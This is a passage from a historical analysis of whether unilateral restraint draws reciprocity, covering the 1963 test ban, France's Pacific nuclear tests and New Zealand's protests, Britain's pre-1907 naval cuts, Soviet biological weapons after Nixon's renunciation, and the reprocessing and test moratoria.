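Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had heard of GRIT only recently and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as sent by a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan, but this does not show that the president read it. Whether Kennedy was following Osgood has less bearing on whether the gestures worked than on whether anyone has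 properly tried the method. Osgood thought a series of planned steps was essential, and a single speech followed by improvisation leaves that out.

### What else changed Soviet policy in 1963?

The Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war eight months before the speech, is a rival explanation for the restraint on both sides. Burr and Montford write that the crisis made both governments more interested in a test ban. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout probably would not have produced the treaty without the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to cut the cost of the arms race. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), a student thesis, compares several explanations for Khrushchev's change of policy and concludes that leaders are most likely to revise their beliefs after a formative event such as the crisis.

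Talks were also already under way. The Office of the Historian's *April 1963* records that Khrushchev discussed a test ban and letters from Kennedy and Macmillan with Western diplomats in Moscow that month. *The New York Times* called Khrushchev's agreement to the Moscow talks the "big new fact" in the speech, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*. He must have agreed before Kennedy announced the halt, so the halt cannot explain that decision.

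Kennedy's speech, including the halt it announced, could still explain what Khrushchev did once the talks began. Khrushchev had refused a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea until late spring, but he accepted one in July. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between the three leaders, and then the speech, with easing tensions. Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. He said this on 26 July, the day after the two sides had initialled the treaty, so it may have been mere politeness. But he had little obvious reason to single out the speech if it had made no impression. His praise is better evidence that the speech as a whole affected him than that the halt did.

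Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. On 18 July he reported to Washington that Khrushchev was mainly concerned with his quarrel with China and wanted as many countries as possible to sign. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev would have wanted a treaty whatever Kennedy did about atmospheric tests.

The halt in bomber production looks more like reciprocation because it was not on the agenda in Moscow. To be sure, a historian would need to know how many bombers the Soviet Union had planned to build. Khrushchev had long preferred missiles and might have been giving up aircraft he no longer wanted. The two governments negotiated the hotline, so it was an agreement rather than a reciprocal concession.

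Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops in central Europe, and says that such initiatives continued under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. These steps are promising evidence because the two sides took them without a treaty. But each needs the same check against what the Soviet Union would have done anyway.

The treaty is ambiguous evidence in the dispute over verification because it was binding but gave neither side a right of inspection. The negotiators had failed for years to agree on how inspectors would tell underground tests from earthquakes, and they reached a deal by leaving underground tests out. They banned the tests that each side could detect best by its own means. Even so, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the treaty only on conditions that included expanding those means.

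Both countries then moved their testing underground. Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped the superpowers go on developing weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race. In the summer of 1963, Kennedy's initiative probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a bargain that both men had other reasons to want. There is only weak evidence that Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests changed Soviet behaviour by itself.

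### Laboratory tests

One case cannot show whether Osgood's rules work when its outcome has so many possible causes. In the 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz called such initiatives "a strategy in search of a theory". Psychologists looked for that theory in the laboratory.

In a typical experiment, a student plays many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for points against an opponent who appears to be another student but follows the experimenter's instructions. Some opponents announce cooperative moves and then make them, while others play tit-for-tat or cooperate whatever the student does. Because students are assigned to opponents at random, a consistent difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the opponent's strategy. No such comparison is possible for 1963, because it is a single case and the missile crisis could also explain Khrushchev's behaviour.

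Svenn Lindskold, an American psychologist who ran several of these experiments, reviewed the evidence in 1978 and found broad support for GRIT. Players cooperated more when the opponent announced that it would cooperate, and came to trust one that repeatedly kept its word. Equal power helped protect a conciliatory player from exploitation. Unconditional cooperation did less well, because many players took advantage of an opponent that never retaliated. In some of Lindskold's experiments, GRIT also drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat. This fits the theory, since a player who only copies the other's moves cannot end a run of mutual defection. But an opponent using GRIT also communicates, so if the tit-for-tat opponent is silent, the communication may explain the difference.

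Results on retaliation are less clear. In one experiment, students could fine a programmed opponent, which fined them back by the same amount, by a different amount or not at all. The opponent then began promising to cooperate, and kept its promises. Students who had received an equal fine cooperated more at first than those who had received an unequal one, but the difference faded, probably because the opponent never punished anyone for exploiting its promises. This supports Osgood's advice to keep the means of retaliation. However, the opponent that had not fined anyone did not do significantly worse than the one that had returned equal fines, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a state must first prove its toughness.

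Experiments with students playing for points are a poor guide to how much a government would concede. Students have no generals, voters or allies to satisfy, and they lose only a few points if exploited, while a government might lose a war. Students also know the payoffs, whereas the two sides in an arms race may disagree about what the payoffs are. Perhaps most importantly, a player usually sees the opponent's move at the end of each round. The experiments can show that announcing a concession causes people to cooperate when they can see that it was made, but they provide very little evidence about concessions that the other side cannot observe.

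### Forty years of coded news

*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) tests for reciprocity by studying what the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and China did across many events over about forty years. Several schools of thought, from game theory to psychology, had recommended combining cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses, but critics doubted that countries behave as these theories require.

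The study used event data. Coders read news reports, note who did what to whom, and give each act a score, positive for cooperation and negative for conflict. Adding up the scores for each week or month produces a series for each country's behaviour towards another, such as Soviet behaviour towards the United States. The researcher then estimates how well each series can be predicted from its own past and that of the others. Soviet behaviour looks like bureaucratic routine if it depends mostly on earlier Soviet behaviour, and like reciprocity if earlier American behaviour improves the prediction.

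How much a rival reciprocates matters, as well as whether it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet score each month equals half its own score from the month before plus a fifth of the American score from the month before. A single American gesture worth 10 points would raise the Soviet score by 2 points the next month, 1 the month after, then a half, and so on, adding up to 4. If the United States instead became 10 points friendlier permanently, the Soviet score would eventually settle 4 points higher. The Soviet Union would be reciprocating, but returning less than half of what it received. The delay matters too, because a government that expects a response within a month may give up on a rival that needs six.

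Goldstein and Freeman found a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity in the behaviour of all three powers. They also found that the powers responded to each other unevenly, so that a change between two of them could affect how each treated the third. Studies of the superpowers alone had missed this. The finding is consistent with Harriman's view that Khrushchev had China in mind when he dealt with Kennedy. A follow-up article, *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), used the results to build a model of American relations with China. As its title suggests, the article did not assume that the powers fully returned each other's gestures.

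These findings are better evidence that states respond to one another than the laboratory games are, because the actors were real governments with a great deal to lose, but they are weaker evidence about causes. American initiatives were not randomly assigned, and a shock such as the missile crisis could have influenced both governments. Coders who rely on newspapers also miss unreported diplomacy, such as the secret letters that Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev exchanged before the speech. If two governments reach a private understanding and then make public gestures in turn, their bargain will look like unilateral reciprocity in the data.

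The scores also combine words and actions, so a friendly speech counts as cooperation even if no missiles are removed. Two governments could therefore appear to reciprocate for years by exchanging such speeches while their arsenals grew.

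## Can a weaker state's protest change a stronger state's conduct?

Osgood's method requires the state making the first move to have something to give up. New Zealand had no nuclear weapons in 1973, so it could not give some up and invite France to do the same. It could only object to French nuclear tests in the Pacific, which it did by letter, in court and by sending warships. A year later, France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, the protests had therefore "achieved some success".

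### France's tests in the Pacific

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in Algeria in 1960. According to the historian Meltz's *Tristes secrets* (2022), President Charles de Gaulle wanted an independent arsenal partly because the United States would not share its nuclear secrets and had declined a 1958 proposal for three powers to direct nuclear affairs jointly. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, France refused to sign the treaty. Some lawyers argued that so many states had accepted the treaty that its principles now bound everyone. The French government rejected that argument, according to the legal scholar McWhinney.

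The historian Jean-Marc Regnault told a French parliamentary inquiry that Algeria was unsuitable for France's most powerful bombs, because exploding them in the open could have contaminated much of Africa and the rock at the underground site was too fragile to contain them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 10*, 2025). In July 1962, the month Algeria became independent, de Gaulle decided to move the tests to French Polynesia. They began at Mururoa atoll in 1966. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA (2026), counts 46 atmospheric tests in Polynesia by the end of 1974.

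New Zealand had helped Britain test nuclear weapons in the Pacific in the 1950s, but in 1963 it formally objected to French plans to test there. Its main complaint was fallout, which its monitors later recorded over New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, according to the Navy Museum's *French Nuclear Testing at Mururoa*. New Zealand made this complaint through diplomats for ten years, and France went on testing.

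### Letters, warships and a court order

The protests became much more forceful after Labour governments took office in Australia and New Zealand in December 1972. On 3 January 1973, Australia asked France for an assurance that it would hold no more atmospheric tests, but did not get one. In March, New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, wrote to the French government that the tests violated his country's rights under international law, and asked when they would end. France disputed the legal claim.

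On 9 May, both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice. A week later the French ambassador replied that the Court was "manifestly not competent" to hear the case, and France sent nobody to argue it. On 22 June the judges issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that caused fallout while they considered the case.

Kirk had also promised to send a frigate. HMNZS *Otago* left Auckland on 28 June with 242 crew, three journalists and a cabinet minister, Fraser Colman. Kirk said at the dockside that the voyage would ensure "that the eyes of the world are riveted on Mururoa". The opposition leader, Jack Marshall, preferred to rely on the Court and called the voyage a "futile and empty gesture" that would only inflame the dispute.

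The government was careful not to start a fight. *Otago* had permission to fire in self-defence, but Kirk assured France that it would stay out of French territorial waters, and the two navies had arranged a secret radio link to keep the ship out of direct danger. The French navy treated civilians more harshly, boarding the protest yacht *Fri* in mid-July and towing it away.

On 21 July, France exploded a bomb hanging from a balloon while the crew of *Otago* watched from about 35 kilometres away. A second frigate, HMNZS *Canterbury*, then took over, and its crew observed another test on 28 July. Mansfield, New Zealand's acting representative, complained to the UN secretary-general in a letter, *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermonuclear tests* (1973), that France had defied a binding order. The order and the ships had not prevented any tests.

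### A promise that became binding

On 8 June 1974, the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's series. The announcement did not promise an end to atmospheric testing, but French officials gradually made that promise over the next four months. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) sets out their statements in order.

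On 10 June, the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Giscard dropped this qualification on 25 July, when he told reporters he had made clear that the series would be the last. In September his foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to begin underground testing the following year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When a questioner pointed out that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

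Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate in September that France still reserved the right to test in the atmosphere and that Australia had no legal protection if it did. The judges disagreed, holding in their judgments of 20 December 1974 that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or offers anything in return. They found that intention in the French statements taken together. Since Australia and New Zealand had wanted the atmospheric tests to end, and France was now obliged to end them, the judges decided there was nothing left to rule on.

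The judges therefore never decided whether the tests had been illegal. *Word Made Law*, an article on the judgments, suggests that this had a practical advantage, because France might well have ignored a ruling against it. Instead, the judges held France to something its own president had said, which made it harder for a later French government to go back on it. But France had already finished its last atmospheric series before the judgments, so they cannot explain why it stopped, though they may help to explain why the change lasted.

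### Why did France stop testing in the atmosphere?

Giscard's office attributed the move to the stage that France's nuclear programme had reached. The dates support this up to a point. Giscard took office on 27 May 1974, twelve days before the announcement, and France carried out its first underground test in the Pacific on 5 June 1975, according to the Indian diplomat Ray (1975), in *French Nuclear Test*. A new president is unlikely to have thought of the change, settled the technical questions and announced it in under two weeks.

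American records confirm that the preparations began under his predecessor, Georges Pompidou. In *US – French Military Cooperation*, a memorandum of 24 January 1973, the American official Spiers (1973) reported on talks between the two countries' nuclear weapons technicians. The archive's summary of the memorandum describes French underground testing as a possible subject for the next round. In July and August, the French defence minister, Robert Galley, held secret talks in the United States. He asked for help with several weapons problems and with developing underground sites "so that atmospheric tests could end", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records one of his meetings on 27 July. The next day, France carried out the second of the two tests that the frigates observed.

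So French officials were considering underground tests before Kirk wrote his letter, the lawsuits were filed and the frigates sailed, which makes it unlikely that any of these gave France the idea. Earlier protests could have, since New Zealand had been complaining for almost ten years, protest boats had sailed to the test area in 1972, and Australia had asked for its assurance three weeks before Spiers wrote his memorandum.

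Technical readiness also explains when France could stop atmospheric tests better than why it wanted to. According to the CEA, France had carried out 13 tests in tunnels in Algeria between 1961 and 1966, so it already had some experience of testing underground. Galley's request suggests that ending atmospheric tests was now a goal in itself. Foreign protest is an obvious reason for that goal, but there are at least three others.

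France might have moved its tests underground even if nobody had criticised it. It had come to the Pacific largely to test very powerful bombs, and after exploding its first hydrogen bomb there in 1968, it may have had less need to test in the atmosphere. Atmospheric tests also depended on the weather. The French senator Boscary-Monsservin, who toured the site in March 1973, wrote in *Rapport d'information* (1973) that commanders gave the order to fire only when a long list of technical and weather conditions had been met. A French report of November 1974, which the investigative outlet Disclose (2021) quotes, described the balance between safety and the schedule during the final atmospheric series as close to "breaking point". Atmospheric tests were also very public. American, British and Soviet vessels, among others, gathered to observe the explosions in 1973, but after the underground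 test of June 1975, the French defence ministry would not even confirm that it had taken place.

The published figures reveal little about the cost of the change, which might show how much France was willing to sacrifice. Boscary-Monsservin reported that the budget of the directorate responsible for the test centres had fallen from 558 million francs in 1970 to 458 million in 1973. He did not mention underground testing. This and the fall in the budget suggest that no large building programme had started at the centres by early 1973, though other budgets may have paid for the early preparations.

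There is better evidence that the protests influenced what France said. Boscary-Monsservin gave the "virulent" opposition to the tests as one reason for his trip, so politicians in Paris knew about it. In June 1974, less than a month before the hearings, French embassies sent the announcement directly to the two governments that were suing France. The statement from Paris said only that France would soon be able to test underground, but the note to Wellington also said that the coming atmospheric tests would probably be the last. France seems to have chosen those words for the protesters, since it would have had little reason to promise New Zealand anything if it had cared only about its testing schedule.

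The change of president probably mattered too. Pompidou dismissed complaints from Polynesia as those of spoilt children, according to Regnault. In the 1974 election, Giscard's opponent, François Mitterrand, promised the Polynesians a referendum on continuing the tests. By moving the tests underground, Giscard won over some of their opponents in Polynesia without giving up the weapons programme. Pompidou's government might have made the same move later, or without a public promise. In November 1973, four months after the frigates' voyages, Australia told the Court that France had given no sign of departing from the programme it had planned for 1974 and 1975, so if France already had plans for an early end, it had not disclosed them.

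Minutes of Giscard's discussions with his ministers could settle much of this, but French secrecy has made the decision unusually hard to study. Meltz writes that most records of the Pacific tests were inaccessible until 2021, even when they contained no nuclear secrets. A commission then reopened files that officials had withheld from historians and declassified 90 per cent of them. American records show what France asked for in 1973, but French ministers had no reason to tell the Americans how much they minded New Zealand's criticism.

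On this evidence, long-standing objections to fallout were probably among France's reasons for ending atmospheric tests. The evidence that the 1973 protests influenced the decision is weaker. They may have led France to announce it sooner and commit to it more firmly, but France was already looking for a way to test underground.

An episode from 1960 suggests that protesters had more influence when French politicians needed their votes. The government was considering a test site in Corsica, but the plan leaked, the island's elected representatives mobilised against it, and the project collapsed that May. Polynesians had much less power, and de Gaulle's government dissolved the party most likely to resist the test centre. New Zealanders had no votes in France at all. Their lack of electoral power makes the promises of 1974 more impressive, but it also makes it less plausible that foreign protest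 alone was enough.

### What France gave up

France moved its tests underground and continued to develop its weapons. If the protests were meant to slow the French nuclear programme, they failed. The CEA counts 147 underground tests in Polynesia from 1975 onwards, more than three times the number in the atmosphere. France averaged about five tests a year there between 1966 and 1974, and nearly eight a year in the years when it tested underground.

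If the aim was to stop fallout from drifting across the Pacific, the result was much better. New Zealand's government seems to have accepted the distinction between atmospheric and underground tests. When Kirk's successor, Bill Rowling, visited Paris in February 1975, he planned to restate his opposition to all tests but was unlikely to protest formally if France held an underground test during his visit, according to Papers Past's *No Protest*. In April 1976, Giscard repeated to the next prime minister, Robert Muldoon, that there would be no more atmospheric tests but would not say when underground tests would end, according to The Press' *Promise on tests* (1976).

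France has never returned to atmospheric testing, so the change has clearly lasted. But France gave up little by keeping its promise once it could test underground, and breaking it would have brought new protests and breached the Court's judgments. Fifty years of restraint are therefore weak evidence of how long France would have held back if atmospheric tests had still offered something it could not get any other way.

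The case also comes close to passing the fourth test. France had signed no test-ban treaty and admitted no inspectors, and nobody enforced the interim order. Its promise became a legal obligation in December 1974, but the Court could not compel France to comply. Other states did not need inspectors, though, because monitors across the Pacific could detect the fallout from a French explosion, so France could not realistically have resumed atmospheric testing in secret.

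### The protests of 1995 and 1996

In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac ended a three-year halt in French testing and announced a final series of eight tests at Mururoa and neighbouring Fangataufa. Protests spread well beyond the Pacific. New Zealand again sent a ship and asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the 1974 case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. The promise New Zealand had won twenty years earlier did not cover the underground tests France was now conducting.

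France carried out the first test on 5 September. Britain's *The Independent* expected the explosion to revive a campaign that had begun to lose momentum, but judged that Chirac could do little except "tough it out" and try to finish early. According to *France's Nuclear Weapons*, on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, his government said that the test would help to develop computer simulation. The French ambassador to Australia also defended the tests on 5 September, saying they served the national interest.

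France stopped in January 1996 after six tests, two fewer than Chirac had announced. The protests may have led him to cancel those two, or he may have already had the data he needed. He had already said that the series would be the last and that France would then join a comprehensive test ban. The CEA describes how simulation replaced testing as the way to keep French warheads safe and reliable. The protests therefore changed very little about what France had already planned to do.

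The contrast with 1974 is informative because the 1995 protests were probably larger. In 1974, France could satisfy the protesters because it had another way of getting most of what it wanted. In 1995, the replacement for testing was not ready, and French officials believed they needed more explosions to complete it, so Chirac accepted months of criticism to conduct them.

### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

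New Zealand's next dispute was with an ally, the United States. David Lange's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. Early in 1985, New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because it could not be sure that the ship had none on board. Parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987. New Zealand's Ministry for Culture and Heritage (2023) presents the frigates' voyages as a key step towards that law.

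The ban resembled unilateral restraint more closely than the frigates had, because New Zealand gave up American protection under the ANZUS treaty, a defence pact between the two countries and Australia. The United States cancelled joint exercises, restricted the intelligence it shared and, in August 1986, suspended its security commitment to New Zealand. American officials were worried that other allies would copy the ban, so conceding to New Zealand might have lost the United States access to far more important ports.

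After New Zealand banned nuclear-armed ships, American warships stopped visiting, but the US Navy did not remove nuclear weapons from its ships elsewhere or change its policy of not saying which ships carried them. It withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, only after President George H. W. Bush ordered it to in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. His reasons concerned Soviet weapons and the end of the Cold War, and the ban had by then been in place for more than six years without leading to a withdrawal. Someone who knew only the order of events could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ban caused the withdrawal.

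New Zealand did not give way either. Its law had not changed when an American destroyer, the USS *Sampson*, finally visited in 2016, and its ban on nuclear-powered ships still keeps out American submarines and aircraft carriers. By the time of the visit, the United States no longer carried nuclear weapons on its surface ships, so it could send a conventionally powered one without conceding anything.

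## When has a state's restraint gone unanswered?

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union have each shown restraint and sometimes had no response, even over things such as battleships and nuclear tests, which mattered more to other powers than New Zealand's harbours did. Inspection would seldom have helped, because in most of these cases the other government could see the restraint well enough and had its own reasons to ignore it.

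### Britain's battleship cuts before the Hague Conference

When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Britain's new Liberal government had inherited a plan to start four ships of the new type each year, but it wanted to spend less.

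In July 1906 Edmund Robertson, who presented the navy's budget to the House of Commons, announced that Britain would start three battleships that year, along with two ocean-going destroyers instead of five and eight submarines instead of twelve. According to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*, the changes cut the eventual cost of the year's new ships from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million.

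For 1907–08, Robertson planned two of the big ships, and a third only if proposals to reduce armaments failed at the upcoming Hague peace conference. He promised to start them late in the year to show Britain's good faith. Britain had cancelled the 1906 ship without conditions, but its offer on the third ship of 1907–08 was closer to bargaining.

Robertson also had to persuade MPs that the cuts were safe, so he told them that the navy's strength was overwhelming and foreign navies had made less progress than the Admiralty had expected. A German reader could easily conclude that Britain was giving up ships it didn't need. A government determined to dominate the seas could have made the same cuts, so they revealed little about British intentions.

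Arthur Lee, speaking for the opposition, warned that foreigners already suspected Britain of trying to restrict the growth of its rivals. He pointed out that the war minister had talked of giving the world a lead in disarmament while preparing a larger force for service overseas than Britain had ever had. Lee himself had added to German suspicions. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of building the German fleet, recalled in *England and the German Fleet* (1920) a speech Lee gave in February 1905, when he was a civilian member of the Admiralty board. Lee said in it that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had begun.

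Germany declined the invitation before the conference opened. At the end of April 1907, its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told parliament that his government had considered limiting armaments but had not found a formula for it, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported. The British prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, felt obliged to deny that he had raised the subject to embarrass Germany, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Britain and Germany* (1907). At The Hague in July, the German delegate said the question was not pressing. The French government considered it academic, the Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported.

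In August the British delegate, Edward Fry, proposed that governments resume "the serious study of the question", and the conference agreed by acclamation. Fry also offered to exchange building plans every year with any willing power, according to a press report headed *Limiting Armaments*. Britain then went ahead with its third ship. Over the two years it started six of the big ships instead of the eight originally planned.

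The German government responded with a faster shipbuilding programme. Its naval law of 1908, reproduced in Steinberg's *The Novelle of 1908* (1971), required the navy to replace battleships and cruisers after 20 years instead of 25. Germany would now start four large ships a year instead of three until 1911. Tirpitz emphasised that the law did not increase the size of the fleet. But each modern battleship or large cruiser replaced a much weaker ship, so the fleet became considerably stronger.

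The British cuts probably did not cause the German increase. The historian Lambi found that Tirpitz had said as early as 1901–02 that he would bring forward another navy bill, because the existing law would have let the building rate fall to two large ships a year. In his memoir, Tirpitz gave domestic reasons for the timing, saying that the fleet was ageing and that in the summer of 1907 the Liberals and the centre parties were competing to champion the bill. He did not mention the British cuts. The memoir is a self-serving source, written after Germany had lost the war, but Lambi's dates support it on this point.

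Germany also had little reason to accept Britain's offer. A general limit on armaments in 1907 would have preserved Britain's lead, and many Germans saw the proposal as a way for Britain to stay ahead without paying for it. British ministers thought their larger navy was purely defensive because an island empire could starve without it. Verification could not have settled this disagreement, because both governments published their programmes and anyone could count the ships under construction.

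### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks. He said he hoped the example would contribute to peace and understanding between nations. He also endorsed a British proposal for a treaty banning the weapons. The United States gave up little, because its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use and it kept its nuclear arsenal.

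The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention gave nobody a right to inspect. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft, but Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, who studied Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, dispute that the draft contained it.

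By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to expand its own programme, which dated from 1928. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. The expanded programme came to include between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if war approached, and together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start.

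Whether or not Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme, they could see some of the evidence. The United States let American and foreign journalists watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

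Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, draws on interviews that he and Leitenberg conducted with former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history. All the scientists had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. But Alibek joined the programme several years after the decision to expand it, so his account is better evidence of what its staff believed than of what the leaders believed in 1971.

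Zilinskas is confident that the heads of Soviet intelligence could see from their own reports that the American programme had ended, but he thinks they may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength in its reports to the General Staff, the armed forces' planning body, which used the figures to win money from the Politburo. Political leaders who saw only the exaggerated reports would have struggled to dispute them.

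American agencies made the problem worse. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army ran a campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to pass the false claim that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

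It is unclear how much damage the deception did. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the joint history as suggesting that it "may have led" to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, makes the weaker claim that the campaign may have reinforced an existing belief. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the campaign had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. These claims are compatible, since false reports could have encouraged Soviet officials to produce more anthrax without being the reason for the whole programme.

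The Soviet Union had strong reasons to expand its biological weapons programme in any case. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. Colleagues credited him with saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He may never have said this, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the programme's most influential advocate. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought it was achieving nothing.

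According to Zilinskas, Nixon's decision may have helped those officers by strengthening their view that the Soviet Union did not need biological weapons. This is the most promising sign that the American example had any influence in Moscow. Zilinskas suggests that Smirnov probably answered that the United States had merely moved the work to private companies and universities. Such a claim is very hard to refute by observation, because closing a known laboratory does not show that there is no hidden one.

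American restraint could therefore encourage Soviet expansion whether or not Soviet officials believed it was real. An official who thought the Americans were lying had a reason to keep up with them, while one who thought they had stopped could see a chance to acquire a weapon that the Soviet Union's rivals lacked and could not prepare for. Zilinskas lists technological surprise among the programme's attractions, along with the weapons' possible use against China's much larger population. He cannot show how much each argument mattered, because the relevant Soviet files remain closed and much of his account is inference.

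The Soviet Union's decision at the end of 1971 to make more of the weapons is better evidence about unilateral restraint than its behaviour after April 1972. When it made that decision, it had seen its rival give the weapons up, and no treaty yet forbade it to make them. After April 1972 it was breaking a promise, so its behaviour from then on is evidence about treaties without inspection.

### The American halt to reprocessing

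Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel in acid to separate the plutonium and remaining uranium from the waste. Plutonium can fuel power stations, but a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test convinced many American officials that commercial reprocessing would bring other countries close to a bomb.

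In October 1976 President Gerald Ford said that the United States should not go ahead with reprocessing unless there was good reason to think the world could control the danger. He asked other suppliers to stop exporting the technology for at least three years. His successor, Jimmy Carter, went further in April 1977 and put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. He also refused federal money for a plant that a private consortium had largely built at Barnwell, South Carolina.

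Carter mainly hoped that countries without reprocessing plants would decide not to build them. He said he was not trying to impose his will on France, Britain, Japan and West Germany, which already had plants and had less oil and gas of their own. His government still wanted them to reconsider, and it began an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle partly to persuade them. The study ended in early 1980 without agreement that reprocessing should stop.

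France expanded its plant at La Hague in Normandy. Foreign electricity companies, including Japanese ones, helped pay for a large new section that opened around 1990. In Britain, a judge held a public inquiry in 1977 into a proposed plant at Windscale, in north-west England. Objectors argued that Britain should follow the American example, but the judge recommended building the plant, and parliament approved it in 1978. The British plant also relied heavily on Japanese business.

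Japan had just finished a small reprocessing plant at Tokai when Carter made his announcement. Much of Japan's nuclear fuel came from the United States, which had a contractual right to object to its reprocessing. After difficult negotiations, the two governments agreed in September 1977 that the plant could process up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. The United States obtained this temporary limit through its legal rights over the fuel. Japan did not follow the American example, and later began building a much larger plant at Rokkasho.

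These governments disagreed with the United States about the value of plutonium, and their disagreement didn't depend on doubting that the Americans had stopped reprocessing. The oil crisis of 1973 had frightened countries that imported most of their energy, and France and Japan were developing breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium and could wait. The American halt also removed a potential competitor for reprocessing contracts, although there is little sign that this influenced the French or British decision.

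A small change to the payoffs used earlier in this report shows why reassurance could not work. Suppose France valued reprocessing by both countries at 2, as before, but a halt by both at only 1. It would then keep reprocessing even if it were certain that the United States had stopped. Repeating the game would not help, because France would prefer both countries reprocessing to both halting, so an American threat to resume would not deter it. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock. To change France's behaviour, the United States would have had to change what France wanted, for example by guaranteeing it cheap uranium for decades.

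The appeal to stop exports had more success. In December 1976, less than two months after Ford's statement, France announced that it would sign no new contracts to sell reprocessing plants abroad. West Germany adopted a similar policy in June 1977. Given the timing, Ford's initiative may have influenced them, but the main suppliers had been negotiating common export rules in London since 1975, and American diplomats were pressing hard. France and West Germany also gave up much less by losing a few export orders than they would have by closing their own plants.

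### Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests

In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would halt all its nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He invited the United States to join and said that the halt would continue if it did. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev still extended the halt several times, including after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986.

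The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests in Nevada during the Soviet moratorium. Counts differ slightly because it did not announce every test at the time. In December 1986 the Soviet government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested a device on 26 February, after more than eighteen months without testing.

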